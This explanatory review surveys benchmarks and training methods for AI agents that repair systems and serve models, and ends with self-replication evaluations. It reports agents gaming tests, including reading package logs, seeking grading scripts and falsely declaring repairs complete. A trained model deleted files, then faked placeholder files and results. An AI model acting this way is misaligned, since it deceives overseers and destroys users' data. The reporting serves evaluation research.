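In one example, the first agent wrote zeros over part of the file headers of two shared libraries, `libsqlite3` and `libz`. The data analysis package pandas then failed to import, and some basic Linux commands stopped working. The import error points to pandas, but reinstalling only pandas would probably not help because the damage is in other files.

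The method produced 1,655 repair tasks from 29 projects. On average, a task starts with about 20 failing tests and 30 passing ones. The passing tests can reveal a repair that breaks something else.

The tasks are hard even for what Lin and colleagues call strong language models. Running with OpenHands, these models produced 417 successful attempts, so they solved at most a quarter of the tasks. The researchers later removed 126 of these attempts from their training data because they had either taken fewer than 20 steps, which suggested an easy task, or used shortcuts such as reading the logs of the package manager Conda. Reading these logs amounts to reading the answer in a test, although an administrator repairing a real machine would be right to start by checking which packages changed recently.

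The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on successful repairs and records of other programming work. They tested the resulting small model, LiberCoder-32B, on Terminal-Bench with OpenHands.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 1.0 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| LiberCoder-32B | 38.9 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 13.9 |

On version 1.0, the model's pass@3 rose by more than 20 points in both system administration and debugging, so it probably also became better at repairs. However, these are general terminal tasks, and the scores don't measure how many of CLI-Gym's own broken environments the model could restore.

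### Incidents on live services

Incident-response benchmarks require the agent to keep a service running for its users, which EnConda-Bench and CLI-Gym do not. They usually use web applications made up of many small services in Kubernetes. A fault in one service often appears as an error in another, so the agent has to trace the error to its source using logs and measurements.

AIOpsLab and ITBench, two of the first such benchmarks, are from early 2025, and their original scores are outdated. AIOpsLab splits an incident into separate tasks for detecting the fault, finding where it is, explaining it and repairing it. ITBench counts a repair as successful once the alert stops. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a script that kept restarting the services could clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the fault.

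SREGym has 90 problems, including 34 from these two earlier benchmarks. The faults the agent must fix include wrong network ports, missing settings, programming errors, overload and failing disks. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and then repairs the live system. A language model grades the diagnosis with a checklist, while programs test whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

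The researchers ran each agent three times per problem. In a second set of runs, they added "noise" (brief, harmless disturbances such as dropped network packets). Stratus, in the table, is an incident-response harness that can undo a failed repair and try another.

| Harness and model | Correct diagnosis (%) | Successful repair (%) | Both (%) | Both, with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
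| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 54.8 | 39.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 45.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 27.4 | 26.7 |

Noise from harmless disturbances lowered every agent's diagnosis score. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they saw, even if it was one of these disturbances. Home servers have similar distractions, such as old log warnings unrelated to a current crash.

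In runs without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3% of the problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, it both diagnosed and repaired the fault successfully in only 17.9% of runs. One of these problems simulates a disk with occasional read errors. Stratus and Claude Code always blamed the application, and neither checked the kernel's messages or the disk's health report. An agent on an old home computer could easily encounter this fault.

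None of the models in the table is small, but Qwen3.8-27B scored about the same as one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Vals AI's tests. If that similarity carried over to SREGym, a good small model could repair most of its simpler faults. However, Qwen used almost twice as many tokens per task as Sonnet on Terminal-Bench, and incidents already require long contexts. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 1.5 million tokens per SREGym problem. A small model on a slow home graphics card might not finish the equivalent work within the 30-minute limit.

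### The right cause and the wrong repair

A correct diagnosis helps but doesn't guarantee a successful repair. Clark and colleagues found that agents repaired 68–89% of faults after a correct diagnosis and 22–62% after a wrong one. Some agents succeeded after a wrong diagnosis because they applied a common remedy for the symptom. Others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. In runs without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

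Repairs fail more often when the model has to choose one in advance. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 302 incidents in a web shop built from small services. For each incident, a model had to name the faulty service and choose a repair action and its target from the options allowed for that incident. The strongest models, which could look up reference material, named the right service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when a method correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid repair 39.5–62.0% of the time.

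Restarting the affected service is a typical mistake. If a service can't find another service's network address, restarting it won't fix the address lookup. If a service runs out of memory, it may need a higher memory limit, and starting more copies of an unrelated service won't help.

The researchers also replayed the chosen repairs on a live system. A Qwen model, which may not be small, chose a valid repair that restored the service in 146 of the 302 incidents (48%).

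The higher repair rates in SREGym suggest that feedback matters as much for repairs as it does for installations, although the faults and models differ. An unattended agent should therefore test each repair and be able to undo it. Trying one remedy after another is safe only if none of them destroys anything, and emptying `pg_wal` even once would destroy data.

Database repair is hard even for the best models. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has 454 test cases with live PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. The faults have 17 basic causes, including a lack of storage space, wrong settings and transactions that block each other, and some cases combine several. The score depends on how well the database performs after the repair and on the quality of the agent's report, including whether its actions were safe. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 56.24, and most agents scored below 45. The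 researchers chose cases for their difficulty, so everyday faults should be easier.

Human administrators still do far better than automated systems on another database benchmark, DBA-Bench. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the benchmark's PostgreSQL scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### Repairs that are incomplete or do not last

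In Incident-Arena, agents have an hour to repair a live application, such as a web shop or a business management system. After the agent finishes, the verifier sends the application traffic for three minutes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed. Ten combinations of model and harness made a total of 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks. The best combination, at its best reasoning setting, succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. Averaged over all settings, success rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

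The agents typically took the first correct action within about three minutes. In the twelve tasks with several faults, they often stopped after repairing only some of the faults. Of 595 attempts with a partial repair, only 15 passed, but the agents declared 549 complete.

In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered. For example, some services were still restarting, or the fault had left duplicate records that the agent needed to remove. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already corrected. In one case, it raised the number of database connections to the right value and then raised it again beyond the allowed maximum.

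Longer reasoning would therefore help a small model only to a limited extent. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the success rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be chance, while the cost more than doubled. An agent would address the failures more directly by checking the service under normal load and then leaving it alone. For example, it could run a fixed test several times over ten minutes after each repair and make no further changes if the service passes.

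InfraBench also tests whether repairs last. It has 12 tasks on containers, virtual machines and physical computers, such as restoring power to a server, repairing a storage array and recovering a crashed database node. Gao and colleagues grouped the verifier's checks by purpose:

| What the check tests | Checks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| The system works after the repair | 91.5 |
| The repair lasts, for example through a restart | 80.9 |
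| The agent cleaned up afterwards | 38.9 |

The three groups contain different tasks, so the figures do not follow the same repairs from start to finish. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks, and nearly every agent in one of them left a marker that listed the incident as open. For a home agent this might be a minor fault, unless a later session reads the marker and starts repairing a working system.

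Perfect repairs were less common than these figures might suggest:

| Harness | Model | Perfect attempts, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 28 (77.8%) |
| Qoder CLI | GLM 5.2 | 22 (61.1%) |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17 (47.2%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 (36.1%) |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12 (33.3%) |

Sonnet 4.6 did much worse here than in SREGym, so estimates of a small model's ability based on Sonnet's scores vary widely with the test. Some agents also looked for the grading scripts, especially in the SQLite task, which may have raised their scores.

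### When the agent's own machine fails

None of these seven tests plants a fault in the agent's own program, its model server or the computer that runs them. Incident-Arena keeps the agent in a separate container from the faulty services, and the agent can still reach its model through the restricted network. SREGym gives the agent separate tools for reading measurements and changing the cluster.

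CLI-Gym comes closest, because the agent works inside the damaged container, where even basic commands may fail. But damage to that container doesn't affect a model running elsewhere.

In InfraBench, agents have administrator rights and can cause new faults. If an agent disables a network interface or makes another machine unreachable, the damage counts against it. If the environment is too damaged for the verifier to run, the attempt scores zero. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could recover after cutting itself off.

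In the full-disk example, suppose the harness stores its records on the same disk as the database. It may crash when it tries to save the first command, before the model can run `df`. If a supervisor program restarted the harness, the harness would crash again because the disk would still be full. The owner could prevent this by reserving disk space for the harness, or by having a simple script delete old package downloads whenever space runs low.

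## What specialised training changes

A small model may fail at terminal work because it is too small or because it has had too little training on terminal tasks. More training doesn't increase the memory a model needs, while a larger model may not fit on the graphics card of someone running an agent at home. Experiments that test the same model before and after training on terminal tasks help to separate the two explanations.

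The older Qwen3 models mainly lacked training on these tasks, although the larger ones gained much more from it than the smaller ones. The newer Qwen3.6-27B gained almost nothing from training that raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points.

### Size without practice

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters score 2.5%, 4.0% and 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without specialised training. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters therefore added less than one solved task per run. *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly higher scores for the two larger models, but the 32-billion-parameter model (4.1%) again did no better than the 14-billion-parameter model (5.2%).

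Size has a clearer effect in other tests. In the PIPer experiments, the largest of these models wrote six times as many working installation scripts as the smallest, and Qwen3.5 scores on Terminal-Bench rise steadily with size. The effect may be weaker elsewhere because a terminal task requires many correct steps in a strict format, and a model without practice at such tasks fails before its additional knowledge can help.

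Hua and colleagues then trained all three Qwen3 models on the same 6,000 trajectories. The models' scores rose to 10.9%, 23.0% and 33.4%, so the largest now solved about three times as many tasks as the smallest.

### Learning from a stronger model's recordings

The three models learned by supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts many tasks while the harness records its messages, its commands and their output. The small model then learns to predict what the teacher wrote at each step. For example, if a web server's log shows that a port is in use and the teacher responds by looking up the process on that port, training makes the small model more likely to write the same command at that point.

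Four teams trained Qwen3 models in this way and tested them with Terminus 2. They obtained their recordings differently:

- Pi and colleagues collected 490,500 trajectories. About a third are mathematics problems that they converted into terminal tasks.
- Pan and colleagues had an agent write each new task inside a container, where it also had to run the solution and the tests. The teacher made 14,040 attempts at these tasks, of which 5,004 passed. A language model then removed recordings that were very short or in which the supplied files gave away too much, leaving 3,221.
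- *Terminal-World* starts from "skills", which are instructions that people write and share for agents. The method turned 1,000 of them, and combinations of them, into 5,723 tasks. The whole set cost about $1,000 to produce, or $0.17 per trajectory.
- Hua and colleagues discarded two thirds of their candidate tasks. They kept a task only if one agent failed without a hint and another succeeded with one.

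| Source | Trajectories | Teacher | 8 billion (%) | 14 billion (%) | 32 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | 490,500 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 27.4 |
| *Terminal-World* | 5,723 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 31.5 |
| Hua and colleagues | 6,000 | Kimi-K2.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 33.4 |
| Pan and colleagues | 3,221 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | – | 22.5 | 31.8 |

Pan and colleagues' models scored 2.3 and 4.4 points higher than Pi and colleagues' models, with less than a hundredth of the training trajectories. Pi and colleagues report standard errors of 2.7 and 2.4 points, so the smaller training set did at least as well as the larger one but may not have done better.

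### Why a few thousand recordings were enough

A better teacher could explain part of the result. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores 52.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scores about 38%. But *Terminal-World* also used DeepSeek-V3.2 and reached 31.5% with 5,723 trajectories. *Terminal-World* gave its teacher written guidance for each task, then removed that guidance before training so that the small model would learn to work without it.

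Many of the 490,500 trajectories may also have been redundant. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B separately on 6,000 trajectories from each of three sets. The model scored 33.4% after training on their own set, 28.9% after training on the set from Pi and colleagues, and 18.0% after training on TerminalTraj, a set drawn from code repositories. The 28.9% is slightly above the score Pi's team reports for the full set, although the two teams trained the model differently.

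Pi's team found something similar with Qwen3-8B. The model scored 12.4% after training on 139,841 trajectories generated from lists of terminal skills, and 13.0% after training on the full dataset. Training on the mathematics problems alone raised its score to only 5.4%. Within the synthetic tasks, however, scores rose with the amount of data, so the number of trajectories still matters when their quality stays the same.

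The scores in the table are less comparable than they look. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested the 32-billion-parameter model from Pi and colleagues with the default time limits and measured 21.4% instead of the original 27.4%. The paper attributes the gap to time limits, because public attempts to reproduce the result scored near 27.4% with 16 times the default time and near 21.4% with twice the default. The time limit alone can therefore produce a six-point gap, as large as the one between the best and worst results in the last column.

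Peng's team trained three other models on 11,255 trajectories. Qwen3-4B rose from 1.1% to 4.8%, which is still too low to be useful. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a dense model, gained 14 points and reached 18.5%. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B has almost as many total parameters but gained only seven points, reaching 12.4%. These two models come from different generations, so the number of active parameters may not explain the gap between them.

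### Failed attempts as training material

Teams disagree on whether small models should be trained on failed attempts. Pi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all 264,207 recorded attempts at their synthetic tasks, and it scored 12.4%. When they used only the 83,448 successful attempts, it scored 5.1%. The smaller amount of data could explain the drop.

*Terminal-World* compares training on 2,300 mixed recordings with training on 2,300 successful ones. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% with the mixed set and 10.1% with the successful set, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 18.0% and 15.7%. Each gap is only two of the 89 tasks, so both could be due to chance.

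Hua and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-32B, which scored 28.2% after training on all 10,000 recordings and 33.4% after training on the 6,000 successful ones. Pan and colleagues also used only successful recordings and gained another 3.3 points by removing those that were too easy.

Task difficulty may explain the disagreement. If the teacher succeeds mainly on easy tasks, discarding its failures also removes most of the hard tasks and many examples of recovering from an error. Hua's team chose tasks that an agent fails without a hint, so even their successful recordings come from hard tasks.

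### How Tmax generates its tasks

Supervised fine-tuning needs a teacher's recordings. In reinforcement learning, the small model makes its own attempts, and all it needs is tasks with verifiers. Ivison and colleagues developed Tmax, an openly published method of this kind, and used it on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They generate the tasks in three steps:

1. A program draws a random value for each of nine properties. These include the subject area, the skills required, the imagined user, the programming language, the length of the task and the type of verifier.
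2. Gemini 3 Pro writes an instruction, a container recipe, the necessary files and a verifier that match these values.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol looks for faults and repairs the task if it can. The researchers discard the tasks that it can't repair.

One imagined user is an incident responder paged at three in the morning. Combining this user with the subject of debugging and a set of cooperating services could produce a task about a web shop that can't reach its database. The longest tasks need 30 to 60 commands.

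System administration and debugging are two of the nine subject areas, which have roughly equal numbers of tasks. Of the original 14,601 tasks, 13,565 remained after the repairs. Besides the weak verifiers, a common fault was that the container already held the answer or the tests, which affected 10.9% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8% after training on the unrepaired one.

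The tasks are fairly hard. Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than the ones being trained, solved 49% of a sample in one attempt and 60% within eight. Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible, because the researchers did not check that every task has a solution.

### One group of 32 attempts

In each training step, the model attempts eight tasks 32 times each. The method looks only at the outcome of an attempt, as judged by the verifier, and not at the individual commands. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is the difference between that reward and the group's average:

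$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32} r_j$$

If the task is to get a website working again and eight of the 32 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, with 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. A successful attempt has an advantage of $1-0.25=0.75$, and a failed one has $0-0.25=-0.25$. Training then makes what the model wrote in the eight successful attempts more likely and what it wrote in the other 24 less likely, weighting each attempt by its advantage. The advantages add up to zero ($8\times0.75-24\times0.25=0$).

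If all 32 attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from them, even if one attempt was one command short of the solution. It also learns nothing when all 32 succeed. Tmax discards such groups and draws other tasks until the batch is full. Qwen3.5-9B failed every attempt on about 40% of the tasks.

Large groups make it more likely that the model succeeds at least once. If it has a 5% chance of solving a task, every attempt fails 66% of the time in a group of eight, but only 19% of the time in a group of 32. The researchers chose the larger size because training with small groups tended to collapse. But a model that can't solve any of the tasks won't improve with groups of any practical size.

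Because the reward depends only on the outcome, every command in a successful attempt gets the same credit. If the model deletes an unrelated log file while restoring a website, and the verifier checks only the website, training also makes the deletion more likely.

A complete run has 500 steps, or 128,000 attempts, not counting the discarded groups. It usually takes one to two days on eight servers with Nvidia H100 cards, far beyond what a home machine can handle. Renting the containers from Daytona for a 9-billion-parameter model would add about $3,150 to the cost. Ivison and colleagues have published the trained models, so the owner of a home agent can download them and avoid these costs.

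### Tmax results from 2 to 27 billion parameters

The table shows each model's scores before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B first went through supervised fine-tuning because it was too weak to start with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Terminal-Bench Lite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.1 → 18.2 | 1.9 → 5.3 | 1.5 → 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6 → 54.3 | 15.5 → 24.6 | 16.5 → 25.1 |
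| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 → 65.6 | 20.5 → 29.6 | 21.0 → 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2 → 77.4 | 43.6 → 43.9 | 42.7 → 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, both stages | 5.0 → 17.8 | 1.1 → 6.4 | – |

The Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and specialised training did better on all three benchmarks than the 9-billion-parameter model without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the trained 9-billion-parameter model scored 33.0%, about the same as the best of the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B models, and it needs less than a third of the memory. However, it used the researchers' own harness, which suits small models better than Terminus 2.

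Specialised training did not make up for using an older generation of model. After two stages of it, Qwen3-8B scored less than half as much on version 2.1 as Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model half its size that had no specialised training.

The 27-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points on version 2.1, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.9 points. Its gains on the other two benchmarks are also small enough to be chance. Ivison and colleagues attribute the small gains to improvements Alibaba had already made between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the model is both the largest and the only one from the newer generation. Larger models may also need harder tasks or different training settings.

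The trained models' scores on Lite may be slightly too high. The researchers tested each model every 100 steps and reported the version that scored best on Lite, which favours versions that scored well by chance.

For someone choosing a model in late 2026, the release date matters more than specialised training. Without any extra training, Qwen3.6-27B scores higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than every fine-tuned Qwen3 model described here, and Alibaba has released two generations since.

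### When fine-tuning makes a model worse

The recordings that helped Qwen3 did not help Qwen3.5-9B. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned both models on a set of 16,500 recordings from Qwen3.6-27B, and on a set of 327,000 that also included many from earlier projects. The scores from this comparison come from an older version of their harness, so they can't be compared directly with the ones above.

| Model and training | Terminal-Bench Lite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
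|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 41.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small set | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, large set | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, small set | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, large set | 16.4 | 7.9 |

Training on the large set lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on Lite by more than ten points, but the differences on version 2.1 are within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the older recordings came from teachers that were too weak. Almost three quarters of the large set came from Pi and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. But Qwen3.6-27B solves twice as many tasks as Qwen3.5-9B, and training on its recordings didn't help either, so the teacher's ability can't be the whole explanation.

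Training a model on thousands of correct repairs can still make it worse at repairs in general, so anyone who fine-tunes a current model on recordings of their own server should compare it with the original before deploying it.

### Using another harness

Tmax trains a model with one harness, but the person running the agent may use a different one. Ivison and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter model with four harnesses on Terminal-Bench Lite.

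| Harness | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 49.4 | 65.6 | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 42.7 | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 57.8 | 12.9 |
| Terminus 2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 8.2 |

The model improved with all four harnesses, so it learned more than how to use the harness it had trained with. It improved least with Terminus 2.

The choice of harness can still matter more than the training. The trained model scored lower with Terminus 2 or OpenHands than the untrained model did with the researchers' own harness. Changing the harness also takes much less compute than 128,000 training attempts, so it makes sense to try it first when a small model does badly.

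The training also improved the model's results on other kinds of problems. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics, partly because it had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems.

### Tasks that the model wrote for itself

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B replaced both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote, checked and repaired 3,100 tasks, and was then trained on them. Its score rose from 20.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 49.4% to 62.0% on Lite. Training on the full set, which is four times as large and comes from much stronger models, gave 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

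A model can learn from tasks it creates itself because a problem is often easier to create than to solve. Ivison and colleagues give sudoku as an example. The same applies to operational work. Changing a port number in a settings file takes one command, but finding out why the website then stopped loading may take twenty.

Qwen3.5-9B gained almost seven points with no change in size and no tasks or solutions from a stronger model, which is strong evidence that it had lacked practice. In principle, an agent could also write practice tasks that resemble its own server, with the same database and backup scripts, but it would have to rent hardware for the training.

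### Deleted files and a fabricated result

Ivison and colleagues looked briefly through the trained 9-billion-parameter model's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases of misconduct.

In one task, the model had to extract figures from a folder of financial documents and write them to a summary table, but it accidentally deleted the documents. After searching for them and finding they were gone, it created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the table by hand. In its recorded reasoning, it wrote that the evaluation "likely checks the final state".

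In the other task, the model had to work out a secret key by analysing a cipher, but it read the key from the cipher program's memory instead. In its reasoning, it described this as cheating and planned to fix it, but it then submitted the result on the grounds that the task did not forbid it.

Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark, but on a home server no verifier would have rejected them. The owner would have found a complete table and a folder with the right file names, and might not have noticed the loss until they opened one of the documents. An agent that handles irreplaceable files therefore needs read-only access to the originals, or backups that it can't change.

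It is unclear whether the training caused this behaviour, because the researchers report no comparable check of the untrained model. Two cases from a brief check also don't show how common it is. Outcome-only rewards could encourage it, though, because a fabricated result that passes a weak verifier receives the same reward as an honest one.

### Other errors of trained models

Pan and colleagues examined 146 failed attempts by the fine-tuned model, excluding timeouts and technical faults. In 80.1% of them, the model marked the task as complete although its solution was wrong. Fine-tuning on recordings of successful attempts had evidently not taught it to check its work.

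Almost half of the failures (47.3%) involved memory. When an attempt grew too long for the context, the harness replaced earlier steps with a summary, and the model lost track of requirements that the summary left out. Pan's team allowed about 38,000 tokens of input. A home agent with little free memory faces similar limits and could lose an instruction such as "do not restart the database before midnight" in the same way. The harness could prevent this by repeating the original instruction in full after each summary.

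Hua and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the failures of their 32-billion-parameter model. Repeating the same step was the main cause of 23% of them, compared with 0–7% for much larger models. The larger models' failures were more often caused by not checking results properly. A harness can detect repetition more easily than a wrong result. It could, for example, stop the model after it sends the same command three times.

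### A small model that runs commands for a larger agent

Microsoft's Terminus-4B (2026) is a 4-billion-parameter language model that runs commands for a larger agent. Unlike the models above, it doesn't have to handle a whole task alone. Terminus 2, despite the similar name, is a harness.

This division of labour makes sense for a model of this size. Even after Tmax training, the 4-billion-parameter model failed about three quarters of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. At 4 bits per weight, a model this size takes about 2 GB, so it can fit on the same card as a larger one.

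However, the agent still depends on the larger model. If that model runs in a data centre, it cannot supervise the small one when the internet connection fails, and that failure may be the problem the agent needs to fix.

### Gains on operational and coding tasks

Two teams report how much Qwen3-32B gained in each category of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Category | Pi and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
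|---|---|---|
| System administration | 24.4 | 41.7 |
| Software engineering | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Security | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Data processing | 45.0 | 62.5 |
| All tasks | 24.0 | 30.0 |

System administration improved at least as much as the benchmark as a whole, so the gains are not limited to coding. But the category has only nine tasks. Hua and colleagues made four attempts at each, so their gain of 41.7 points is 15 more successes in 36 attempts, which could come from just four tasks. Debugging has only three tasks, on which the model trained by Pi and colleagues went from no successes to succeeding in a third of its attempts.

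It is less clear that a model needs training on operational tasks to make these gains. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B several times, leaving one subject out of the training data each time. Without the system administration recordings, the model's average over three benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Leaving out networking lowered the average by 0.6 points, build tools by 0.4 and games by 2.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the model did better without the system administration recordings (7.9% against 4.8%). At such low scores, much of this difference is probably due to chance. Peng and colleagues report only overall scores, so the effect on operational tasks is unknown.

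Ivison and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with the same method on other teams' tasks. The model scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training on SWE-Smith, which consists almost entirely of software engineering tasks. This was close to the 29.6% it scored after training on their own balanced set. It scored 24.6% after training on CLI-Gym, whose tasks are environments that an agent broke on purpose. Training on code fixes therefore raised the overall score at least as much as training on environment repairs, but that score doesn't show whether it would also help a model restore a broken server.

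Some training methods also do part of the operational work for the model. Pi and colleagues used nine ready-made containers with each subject's usual packages already installed. In *Terminal-World*, a script installs the necessary packages and starts the services before the attempt begins. Peng and colleagues rejected tasks that need a graphics card, so their model never practised installing the drivers that a self-hosted agent depends on.

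## Self-hosting tests and reports from deployed local agents

An agent that hosts its own model has to keep the model server running, along with everything else on the machine. Several recent works come close to testing this, but the evidence for small models is thin. The main test of building model servers used large models. Some small models have set up a server for a copy of themselves, but those attempts ended once the copy responded. The longest logged deployment used a model too large for a home graphics card, and its owner made the repairs with help from a cloud model.

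### Building a server for a small model

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build servers for three small models. Each agent started with a minimal server that handled one request at a time. The agent had eight hours, one or two Nvidia L40 data-centre cards and no internet connection. It could rewrite any part of the server but could not replace or simplify the model. It also chose how many coding sessions the server would handle at once.

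The researchers then rebuilt the server in a fresh environment and replayed recorded coding sessions for 30 minutes. The score is

$$D=\frac{\text{value of the tokens delivered on time}}{\text{cost of the graphics cards}}.$$

Tokens have a fixed price, and a request counts only if the server meets limits on the time to the first token and the average time per token after that. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the limits were about 10 seconds for the first token and about 48 milliseconds for each later one, or roughly 21 tokens per second. The score is the value of the tokens divided by the cost of the cards, so $3.65 worth of tokens from cards that cost $0.83 gives a score of 4.40. A server fails if it shortens prompts, hangs, or gets clearly fewer test questions right than the original model.

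| Agent's model | Serving Gemma E4B | Serving Qwen3.5 9B | Serving Qwen3.8 27B (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ready-made server | 0.61 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.47 | 4.40 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.97 | 4.34 | 2.01 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 1.75 | 3.18 | 1.48 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 1.59 | 2.84 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.93 | failed |
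| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.87 | failed | failed |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.22 | failed | failed |
| GLM 5.3 | failed | failed | failed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | failed | failed | failed |

None of the 11 models that acted as agents is small. The Claude and GPT models produced a working server every time, while the other five did so in four of 15 cases. If GLM 5.3 fails all three tasks, a model that fits on a home graphics card would probably fail them too.

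A home agent rarely needs to write its own server, because it can install vLLM or SGLang, the two ready-made programs in the comparison. For the 27-billion-parameter model, only three of the 11 agents built a better server. *InferenceBench* (2026) is closer to the home agent's task because its agents have administrator rights and internet access and may install an existing server program. However, they work on an 80 GB Nvidia H100 with the drivers and model weights already in place, so they skip some of the hardest parts of a home installation.

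### Faults that the agents' own tests missed

Many of the agents that failed in ServerBench had tested their servers, but under easier conditions than the final replay. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, added a rule about which requests could start, to keep the server fast. Its server then passed tests with a short prompt and a brief replay. But the rule kept prompts of certain lengths from ever starting, and the server hung on a 315,000-token prompt in the final replay. A home server with this fault could run for weeks before hanging when the agent's context grew to one of those lengths.

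Kimi K3's server crashed the second time it stored the same opening text. Kimi had checked this part of the server, but its check stored the text once, which worked. In 8 of the 11 failed cases, related symptoms had appeared before the agent submitted its server.

Claude Opus 5.5 found a similar fault by making the test harder. It shrank the server's cache, which forced the server to move data in and out constantly and exposed invalid output. The server passed all three repetitions of this test with the repair and none without it. An agent could check an ordinary installation similarly by filling the context window and sending the same request before and after restarting the server.

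Short tests also overstated performance. When Zhong and colleagues scored only the first five minutes of each replay, scores were on average 1.42 to 1.70 times as high as for the full 30 minutes. In one run, Opus 5.5 measured a score of 2.99 over 15 minutes, but the same server scored 0.48 in the final test. The table shows 2.64 for this combination, presumably from a rerun, because the researchers allowed one after a clearly abnormal failure and reported the better result.

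### Setting up a working copy of the agent

Self-replication evaluations test whether an AI system can set up a running copy of itself. Researchers use them to assess the risk of losing control of such systems, but the tasks also involve ordinary system administration. The AI has to prepare a machine, install missing software, start a model server and an agent program, and check that both respond.

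A team at Fudan University ran two such studies. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models too large to count as small. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama 3.1 70B in five.

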